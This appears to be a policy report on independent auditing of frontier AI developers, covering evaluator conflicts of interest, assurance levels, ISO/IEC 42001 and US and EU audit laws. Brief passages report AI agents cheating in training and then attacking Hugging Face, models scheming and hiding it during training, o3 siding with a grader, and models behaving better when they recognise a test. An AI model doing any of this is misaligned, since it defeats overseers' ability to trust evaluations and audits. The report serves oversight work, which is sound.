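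Even if separate teams do the two jobs and the firm restricts what they tell each other, both teams work for the same owners, who would lose business if a harsh report made customers wary of Anthropic's products. Under the minimum conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture would not meet this condition unless its other work for Anthropic is insignificant. Nothing published shows that the arrangement has influenced an evaluation, but it gives readers a reason for doubt that the companies could have addressed briefly.

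Financial auditors have also struggled to stay independent of the companies that pay them. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. The other services meant Andersen could lose more than its audit fee if it displeased Enron, though the fees alone don't prove why its staff acted as they did. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and made a committee of the board, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

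METR avoids this conflict by taking no payment from AI companies for its assessments. It is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The companies do give it access to models, including non-public ones, and free computing for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR has disclosed that this support "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods.

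This candour helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive. METR has also been careful about what it claims. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it insisted that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude wasn't an audit, because it didn't have the necessary access and, under a confidentiality agreement, had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

AEF-1's own rules on conflicts have drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps that he considers glaring:

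- Its check on employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It requires disclosure if a competitor owns part of the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control it.
- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It can't stop developers from using future access to influence present evaluations.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

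He illustrates them with an invented evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a much better-paid job there during the evaluation. Their father has put money into both organisations.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. A standard can require evaluators to wait, say, a year after working for a developer before evaluating it, and can ban job negotiations during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for assessors with a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The Forum's letter already goes further on ownership than AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman reads it, because the signatories reject evaluators owned or governed by any frontier AI company, including competitors. SecureBio also refuses to let any developer control its work.

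A ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer, however, would exclude some of the best evaluators, because few people understand how frontier models are trained and many of them learned it at the companies. A waiting period with full disclosure is more practical than a lifetime ban. Long engagements need a similar compromise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with the people they assess, but a new team needs time to learn the company's systems. Replacing half the team at a time would avoid losing all its knowledge at once.

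Independence from donors is harder to judge. A charity that funds an evaluator may have a founder who owns shares in an AI company. The charity may never interfere with the evaluator's work, and the evaluator may not know about the shares. The standard could still require large donors to declare such holdings and the evaluator to publish the declarations.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

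When a company both chooses and pays its evaluator, it can look for one that will give the result it wants. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that bond sellers could effectively shop for ratings this way before the 2008 financial crisis.

Developers can benefit from shopping around for evaluators even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is a borderline case, and each of three evaluators has an independent 30% chance of giving it a favourable verdict. A developer that hires all three instead of one, and publishes only the most favourable report, raises its chance of a favourable verdict from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to register every evaluation before it starts and to disclose its outcome.

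Small evaluators are especially vulnerable, because losing one large client could close them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore calls current funding for assessors brittle and unsustainable. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a shared fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

If a pooled fund pays for evaluations, there is still the question of who chooses the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats collecting the money, dividing it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate problems.

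| Who pays | Who chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its managers | They can shop for a mild evaluator |
| Developer | An independent committee of its board | The evaluator still wants the next contract, and managers may influence the committee |
| Donors | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors may own shares in AI companies, and the developer can still refuse access |
| Pooled fund | The developer | It can still shop, with other people's money |
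| Pooled fund | The fund's board, by rotation or by lot from a qualified list | Someone has to decide who sits on the board and who qualifies |
| State | A public body | Budgets change, and a government may want its own country's companies to succeed |

If the fund's board draws the evaluator by lot, the developer in the example is back to a 30% chance. A pure lottery could assign a biology specialist to test hacking skill, so the board would have to draw from a separate list for each type of risk. The companies' contributions should depend on something they can't adjust in response to a bad report, such as revenue. A company could still threaten to leave a voluntary fund, which is a reason to prefer one with several large contributors or a fixed commitment of several years.

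Developers could introduce the board-committee model soonest. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is already due to receive Transluce's full findings. The committee could also hire the evaluators and approve their access, as audit committees hire accountants. This would take those decisions away from the managers responsible for the release date, although the committee would still belong to the organisation under review.

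None of these arrangements helps if the developer can refuse to give the evaluator access again. METR's disclosure shows that an evaluator has an incentive to stay on good terms with the developer even without a fee. An agreement can weaken that incentive by fixing the period of access in advance, covering the next model as well as the current one, and letting the developer end access early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. Whoever hires the evaluator should decide whether one of those reasons applies. A voluntary agreement can't make the developer renew it, which is why Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be.

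## How much confidence can an audit give?

An evaluator with good access and fair terms still has to decide how firmly to state her conclusion. Accountants have detailed rules for this. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on almost anything, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law, except past financial accounts. An auditor could apply the same rules to a claim about an AI model.

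Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with attacking a computer network. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor's conclusion about this claim needs:

- a subject, here the filter;
- criteria, which define what counts as a request for help, what counts as blocking it and which products the claim covers;
- evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, since 10,000 test requests tell the auditor little if they all use the same wording;
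- a written conclusion with a stated level of assurance.

The choice of criteria can decide the result. For example, the filter may stop 99% of single messages but only 80% of users who keep rephrasing their request for an hour. The IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for any other, so a developer can't get even a quick audit of a claim as vague as "our model is safe". If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can examine that part alone, but may have to tell readers that the report doesn't cover the rest.

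### Limited and reasonable assurance

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of approving a false claim to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the filter blocked at least 99% of such requests in June." For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether she found anything that makes her believe the claim is materially wrong. For past accounts, accountants call the more thorough engagement an audit and the lighter one a review, as Masomo Msingi's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* explains. The IAASB has kept both levels of assurance in its newer standard for sustainability reports, according to Acts Online's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

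An auditor giving limited assurance can report that "nothing came to our attention" after a long search or a short one. Limited assurance must raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount, but it can fall anywhere from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires the auditor to summarise her work, and readers should check that summary before relying on her conclusion.

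Reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because auditors test samples, much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and they use judgement throughout. The IAASB says that the level of assurance can't normally be quantified, so it isn't the same as a 95% confidence interval. Such an interval accounts for chance in which test requests were chosen, but not for the possibility that the developer gave the auditor a stricter filter than its customers get.

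An auditor's risk of approving a false claim depends partly on the developer. The claim may be wrong to begin with, the developer's own controls may miss the error, and then the auditor may miss it too. The IAASB treats these risks as a matter of judgement, but invented numbers can illustrate how they interact. If 20% of claims start out wrong and the developer's checks catch half of the errors, 10% of claims are still wrong when the auditor arrives. If she misses half of the remaining errors, she will approve a false claim in 5% of her audits. If she misses one in ten, she will do so in 1%. A developer with weak internal checks therefore needs a more thorough auditor.

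### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues adapted assurance levels to frontier developers in January 2026. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing only through the public interface wouldn't qualify.

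Their auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. The subject is the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

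- The auditor examines the main product and overlooks a riskier model that only staff use.
- The developer changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out as an agent, in many small steps.
- The public product is well protected, but a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded internal system and run the model without its safeguards.

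To avoid these errors, auditors have to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including who makes decisions and whether staff cut corners. Hardware matters because chips with no recorded use could be running an undisclosed model.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a much narrower subject. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. But the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the cheating. The outside investigation can neither confirm nor refute this finding, which may be the most important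 one for preventing another attack.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off and its written reasoning visible; some internal information about that system; a few key staff | Most of what the company tells her | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
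| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, incidents and computer use; staff from several departments | That her samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; long-running or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including weights, training data, detailed logs, any relevant employee, and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
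| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Almost nothing the company says; mainly that well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but probably not fraud. The higher levels address the problem of making safety evaluations proof against deception, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem" in a conversation for Lawfare. Brundage and colleagues think countries might eventually need AAL-4 to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

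In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They acknowledged that some other professions wouldn't accept work at this level as an audit. It is probably closer to an accountant's review. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They projected AAL-3 for early 2027 and AAL-4 for late 2027, but these dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

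Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

Transluce's pilot inside OpenAI had access to internal material closer to AAL-2, but its six weeks were too short for that level. An audit should count as AAL-2 only if it meets all the conditions for that level. If access alone were enough, developers would have a reason to offer auditors a great deal of material and very little time to read it.

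The highest levels depend on technology that reduces the need for trust. In August 2026 Google tested some of it with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which was founded by Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI (Kahn, 2026). AVERI and Google ran a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read. Google couldn't see the test questions, AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, and both had to approve the code before it ran.

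AVERI still had to trust Google because, according to MINT Research, the partners couldn't open all of Google's code to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running in the enclave. The model also fitted on one chip, and the partners next aim to use clusters of chips. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. The method is promising for protecting a test, but an auditor would still need other evidence that customers get the same model and that the company isn't running a more dangerous one elsewhere.

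Many contributors to the AAL proposal work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from demand for higher levels. AVERI has less to gain commercially. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it doesn't aim to be the auditor itself, although it planned pilots.

### One filter, audited twice

At AAL-1, the auditor of the developer's filter has three weeks and can switch the filter on and off. With the filter off, she confirms that the model would answer the requests in her test. She then sends 1,000 varied requests with the filter on, and three get through. The Wilson interval puts the true rate at no more than about 0.9%, which is below the permitted 1%. A manager states in writing that every customer has the same filter. She concludes:

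> In three weeks of testing, we found nothing to suggest that the filter on version 3.1 blocks less than 99% of requests for help with network attacks. We relied on the developer's statement that all customers have this filter.

At AAL-2, she has four months. She repeats some of the developer's own tests, reads the release records and interviews staff from several departments. An engineer mentions that four large customers complained because the filter kept blocking their security teams. The records show that the developer switched it off for them. These customers send 8% of all requests. If requests for help with attacks are spread across customers in the same way, the developer blocks only about 92% of them (0.92 × 99.7%). Her conclusion is now quite different:

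> In our opinion, the filter blocks at least 99% of such requests where it is active. The developer's claim about all its customers is incorrect, because four of them, who send 8% of requests, don't have the filter.

The AAL-1 test was accurate, and the manager may not have known about the exceptions. The error was treating the tested product as representative of every product. If the developer had refused to show the release records, the auditor might have had to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the audit.

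At AAL-2, she could still miss the exceptions if nobody had recorded or mentioned them. If the developer has 200 business customers and she checks the settings of ten chosen at random, she will miss all four exceptions about 81% of the time. Checking 50 customers lowers that to about 31%. At AAL-3, automatic monitoring would cover all 200 and alert her whenever someone switched a filter off. At AAL-4, she should also be able to detect a developer that fed false data to the monitoring system.

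Any of these conclusions can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions a conclusion depends on and to downgrade the conclusion automatically when those conditions change. Here, the conditions would include the version of the filter and the list of customers who have it.

### What a certifier checks for ISO/IEC 42001

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, instead covers how a company runs itself. The standard requires the company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and possible effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct problems. The certifier normally reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the documents. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller check every year.

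The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, which belong to a different scheme, contain an example of such a requirement. A company must establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain its audit and assurance policies, and review them at least once a year. An auditor can check all of this without running a model.

A 42001 certifier assessing the filter might ask whether the developer had identified network attacks as a risk, who approved the filter, whether staff tested it before release, and what they did about failures. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum block rate. If the developer's own procedure requires a filter to block 70% of attack requests, and its records show that the filter blocked 72%, staff have followed the procedure.

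A customer can therefore learn from the certificate that the company has a system for managing AI risks, and that a certifier found it in use when sampling it. The certificate may cover only some of the company's products or departments, so the customer also needs to read its scope. The customer can't infer from it how often the filter works or how a given model behaves.

### Are process audits worth having?

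A company can also have a sensible process without knowing how well it works. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes checks on training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns. MINT Research quotes Anthropic's admission that it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of these checks and that the checks missed some faulty environments until after training on them had begun. A certifier could confirm that staff carried out the checks and still not know what share of faulty environments got through.

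An auditor who reviews the development process can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research argues that a model may begin to scheme, or work covertly against its developers' aims, partway through training and hide it by the time of release. Developers could accidentally contribute to this if they respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples. Each correction may be reasonable, but after many of them the model may have learned only to write reassuring text. An auditor would need the history of training decisions to see this.

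The evidence that training changes such behaviour is better than the evidence that models then hide it. Apollo tested different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, which involved breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version 87%. The behaviour became more visible later in training, so this result doesn't show that a final test would have missed it.

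Process audits also stay valid for longer. A developer may change a model within weeks but usually changes its rules for approving a release more slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year and monitoring the models' behaviour continuously. They also point out that disasters often have organisational causes. The International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the 1986 Chernobyl accident on flaws in the reactor's design, human errors and violations of operating rules, and a test of the reactor alone would not have revealed how its operators would behave.

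Certifiers could make process audits more informative by also checking some results. For example, they could pick three safeguards the company had approved and ask an evaluator to test whether they work. Certifiers would also need criteria for a good result. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI assurance has a framework but lacks the right content. Brown writes for an AI auditing firm, which has an interest in the subject, but the filter example supports the point. The IAASB's rules cover how an auditor reaches and words a conclusion, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company organises its work, but neither gives a criterion for deciding whether blocking 99% of attack requests is enough.

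### Lessons from accountants, aircraft makers and hired hackers

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets and publish a conclusion that others rely on. But the public thinks a financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues call this an "expectations gap". AI auditors will probably face the same misunderstanding, especially if developers advertise an AAL-1 check simply as an "audit". American audit inspectors have also repeatedly criticised financial auditors for ticking boxes and neglecting details.

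The comparison with financial audits has limits. Accountants measure almost everything in money and have conventions for how large an error must be to matter. AI auditors have no agreed way to decide how much a model must change before they need to examine it again. Accountants can also ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, whereas AI auditors get most of their evidence from the developer.

Aviation has an excellent safety record, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after the American regulator left too much of the aircraft's certification to the manufacturer. The regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. AI developers that evaluate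 their own models under pressure to release them have a similar conflict of interest.

However, aircraft certifiers work with well-understood physics and can take months over a design, while developers may update an AI model several times in that period. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Methods from aviation don't protect auditors against this evaluation awareness, because aircraft can't do the same.

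Security testing has to account for opponents who adapt. In a penetration test, a company hires experts to break into its systems, and they often combine small weaknesses that a checklist would miss. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a foreign state with more time and money might still succeed where the testers fail. An auditor of the filter should likewise let skilled attackers try to defeat it, in addition to sending 1,000 prepared requests. But penetration testers mainly help a client find and fix faults, and often report only to that client, so a developer that wants to use their work to reassure the public still needs someone to write a conclusion that outsiders can read.

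## What do laws require, and who may act as an AI auditor?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to pass a law requiring frontier developers to pay for an outside audit, which will be required every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which mainly require disclosure.

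A law can require a developer to test its model, to have outsiders test it, or to have an auditor check whether the company follows its own rules. Accounts of these laws often confuse the three duties. For example, a developer's published rules might say that staff will test every new model's hacking skill for 20 days and postpone the release if the model takes over a practice network. An outside evaluator would run new tests and might find a skill that the staff missed. A compliance auditor would ask for the test records and the release decision, and could finish the audit without running the model. If the staff ran a poor test for 20 days and the rules set no standard of quality, the auditor would have to report that the developer had complied.

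| Text | Status | Must the developer test? | Must outsiders test? | Must someone audit compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Yes, including simulated attacks | No, but the Commission can order its own evaluation | No |
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Yes, to the quality set out in Appendix 3 | Yes, with two exceptions | No yearly outside audit |
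| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It must publish and follow its own framework for assessing catastrophic risk | No, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Much as in California | The framework must address outside evaluations | Yes, every year, from January 2028 |
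| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | It promises internal controls | It promises independent assessment of safety controls | It promises an outside auditor, with no legal penalty |

### The European code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since no harmonised standard for these models exists, most developers rely on the code of practice instead. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

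Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter comes closest in these texts to a standard for evaluations. It calls for internal validity (no leaked answer or other flaw distorts the result), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Evaluators must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's abilities. They also need suitable skills, access and time (for example, at least 20 business days).

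Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that the developer has already assessed, or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The appendix suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for developers that find nobody is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers only four days of access through a chat window may well get no qualified applicants. An auditor should therefore ask to see the terms of the call and the replies.

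SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't prove a breach of the code, because the code gives 20 days only as an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

The European Commission has a stronger power than any of the American states has. If a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

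### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California applies these duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can release the model without outside evaluation if it discloses this.

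Developers report to California on catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the state legislature's *SB 53* exempts those reports from public-records requests.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. But shortly before the Illinois governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for checking whether developers follow their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem.

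According to LegiPlex, California's SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a requirement.

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The first audit reports may not appear until well into 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditor access, report contents, record retention and publication of results. The framework the auditor checks must cover cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models that only staff use. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law strengthens internal whistleblower channels,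 which could help auditors learn about undocumented practices.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) welcomes the law as a move away from relying only on what developers write about themselves, although the auditor still measures the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. If a developer promises to "give an outside evaluator at least 20 business days with the final model", the auditor can find a breach when the evaluator got only 15, but she can hardly ever find a breach of a promise to "involve outside experts where appropriate". Yearly audits therefore give developers a reason to make vaguer promises, unless the state also sets a minimum for what they must promise in a framework.

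### The White House accord and the Frontier Act

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Under the accord, no regulator can fine a company that breaks its promise.

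ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord. Some of that work fits those commitments, such as Apollo Research's check on whether OpenAI would detect subversion by its models, but Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. The accord needs a definition of "auditor" before anyone can judge whether the six companies have kept to it.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Its supporters include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. Jefferson Public Radio reported in early October that Lieu had called for a committee vote in September, so the bill was still at an early stage. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

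### Certifiers, accreditors and an auditor of auditors

A duty to hire an auditor does little good if anyone can claim to be one. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI. It quotes the British Standards Institution's warning of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The institution sells certification, and stricter rules would hurt some of its competitors, but customers comparing two certificates do need to know whether the certifiers did comparable work.

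ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this for one type of work, certifying a company's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which has these main rules on impartiality:

- A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems. If one of its people advised a company privately, that person must stay out of the company's audits for at least two years.
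- If the certifier has carried out a company's internal audits, it must also wait at least two years before certifying that company.
- The people who decide whether to grant a certificate can't be the ones who carried out the audit.
- The certifier has to keep looking for threats to its impartiality. The standard acknowledges that payment by the client is one.

The certifier must define what knowledge each role needs and show that its people have it. ISO/IEC 42006 extends this requirement to AI. An auditor who has spent ten years checking factories' quality records may know how to sample documents but not why a change in training data could invalidate a risk assessment. The certifier must then train her or add someone who has that knowledge.

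A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that a certifier follows these rules. It reviews the certifier's procedures and its staff's qualifications, visits its offices, and watches its auditors audit a real client. It then accredits the certifier for a defined scope and returns regularly to check again. If it sees an auditor accept every answer from a client without asking for records, it can demand changes before granting accreditation or suspend the accreditation later. Certifiers can also sell certificates without accreditation, so customers have to check whether a certifier is accredited.

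The British government chose to start with individual practitioners. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes that a group of experts write a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, then describe the skills practitioners need and the information companies should give them. This work could later support a scheme to certify or register professionals. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Building a profession this way is slow, but it suits a field that doesn't have technical standards yet. Without a written standard, an accreditor can't assess a firm, but a professional body can at least ask its members to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse work they don't understand.

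Brundage and colleagues want a stronger overseer, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. Firms that audit American listed companies must register with the board. It writes auditing standards, regularly inspects the firms' completed audits, and can fine or bar firms that fall short. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a levy, so its funding doesn't depend on any auditor's goodwill. A similar board for AI could read an auditor's notes from a completed audit of a developer's filter and ask why she accepted a manager's word that every customer had the filter.

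Copying the board now would be difficult for two reasons. Its inspectors judge audits against detailed standards, which AI auditors lack, and the market for frontier audits is tiny. If only five organisations can do the work, barring one removes a fifth of the capacity, so an overseer may hesitate even when it has good reason to act. A new AI board could begin by checking things that don't depend on mature test methods, such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and whether the evidence on file supports the auditor's conclusion.

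### AB 1405: California's register of auditors

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors, although it doesn't yet require any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which covers auditor registration, and SB 813, which covers a higher credential. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, industry associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, while the privacy group Oakland Privacy supported it.

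According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer has followed its SB 53 framework would count. A test of a model's biological skill, like SecureBio's, probably wouldn't, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. The register may therefore not cover the most technical part of the field.

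To register, auditors give the state their contact details, any accreditations and a list of the California laws under which they audit. They also submit their standard procedure, which must name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They can black out trade secrets. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The law doesn't require officials to test whether the procedure works, so an auditor could register with a well-documented method that doesn't work.

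The independence rules have more force.

| What AB 1405 forbids | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | The auditor owns shares in the developer | Reasonable pay from the developer for the audit |
| Auditing one's own work | A firm designs a developer's release controls and then audits them | Auditing a control to which the firm made no material contribution |
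| Seeking or accepting a job with the developer during the audit | The lead auditor negotiates a salary before finishing her report | Taking the job the week after |
| Assigning someone who worked for the developer on the same subject in the past 12 months | A former head of safety testing audits those tests after six months | Assigning a former employee who had no material part in the subject |

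An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the developer within 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped that rule, which leaves a serious gap because an auditor who hopes for a job can wait to discuss it until she has signed a favorable report. The ban on covered relationships might apply to Accenture's two roles at Anthropic if its evaluation there counted as a covered audit, because a large sales partnership is a business relationship that many people would expect to influence a report.

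The report must set out the scope, the results with supporting documents, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its internal safety rules. The auditor must sign and date a statement that she complied with the law. She must also list what she didn't assess and any material gaps in her evidence or access, such as release records the developer withheld. The report goes to the developer, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor also doesn't have to say whether she is giving limited or reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same conclusion could rest on very different amounts of work.

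Auditors must keep the report and the documents behind it for at least ten years. If a harm came to light in 2035, a court could see what the auditor knew in 2028, even if the developer had replaced the model many times since.

The auditor must also follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". She could use ISO/IEC 42001 to audit a management system, but if she were testing whether an agent's safeguards work, she could reasonably argue that no appropriate standard exists yet.

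Licensed accountants can instead meet the law's requirements on independence and report contents by following their own profession's rules, including the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. The AICPA's rules are detailed and well tested, so this isn't necessarily a weakness. However, accountants can also meet the requirement that the audit team has the right expertise this way. They still owe a general professional duty of competence, but a complaint that an accounting firm had misunderstood a model would go to the California Board of Accountancy, which has little reason to employ AI specialists.

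Enforcement starts with complaints. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the state's website, and the law protects the auditor's employees if they do. Officials can then investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Unlike the PCAOB, they have no duty to inspect audits routinely. A bad audit that satisfies the developer may never produce a complaint, since usually no one else outside the audit firm has read it.

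### SB 813: a credential that can matter in court

The second law creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risk. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria, which must at least consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses.

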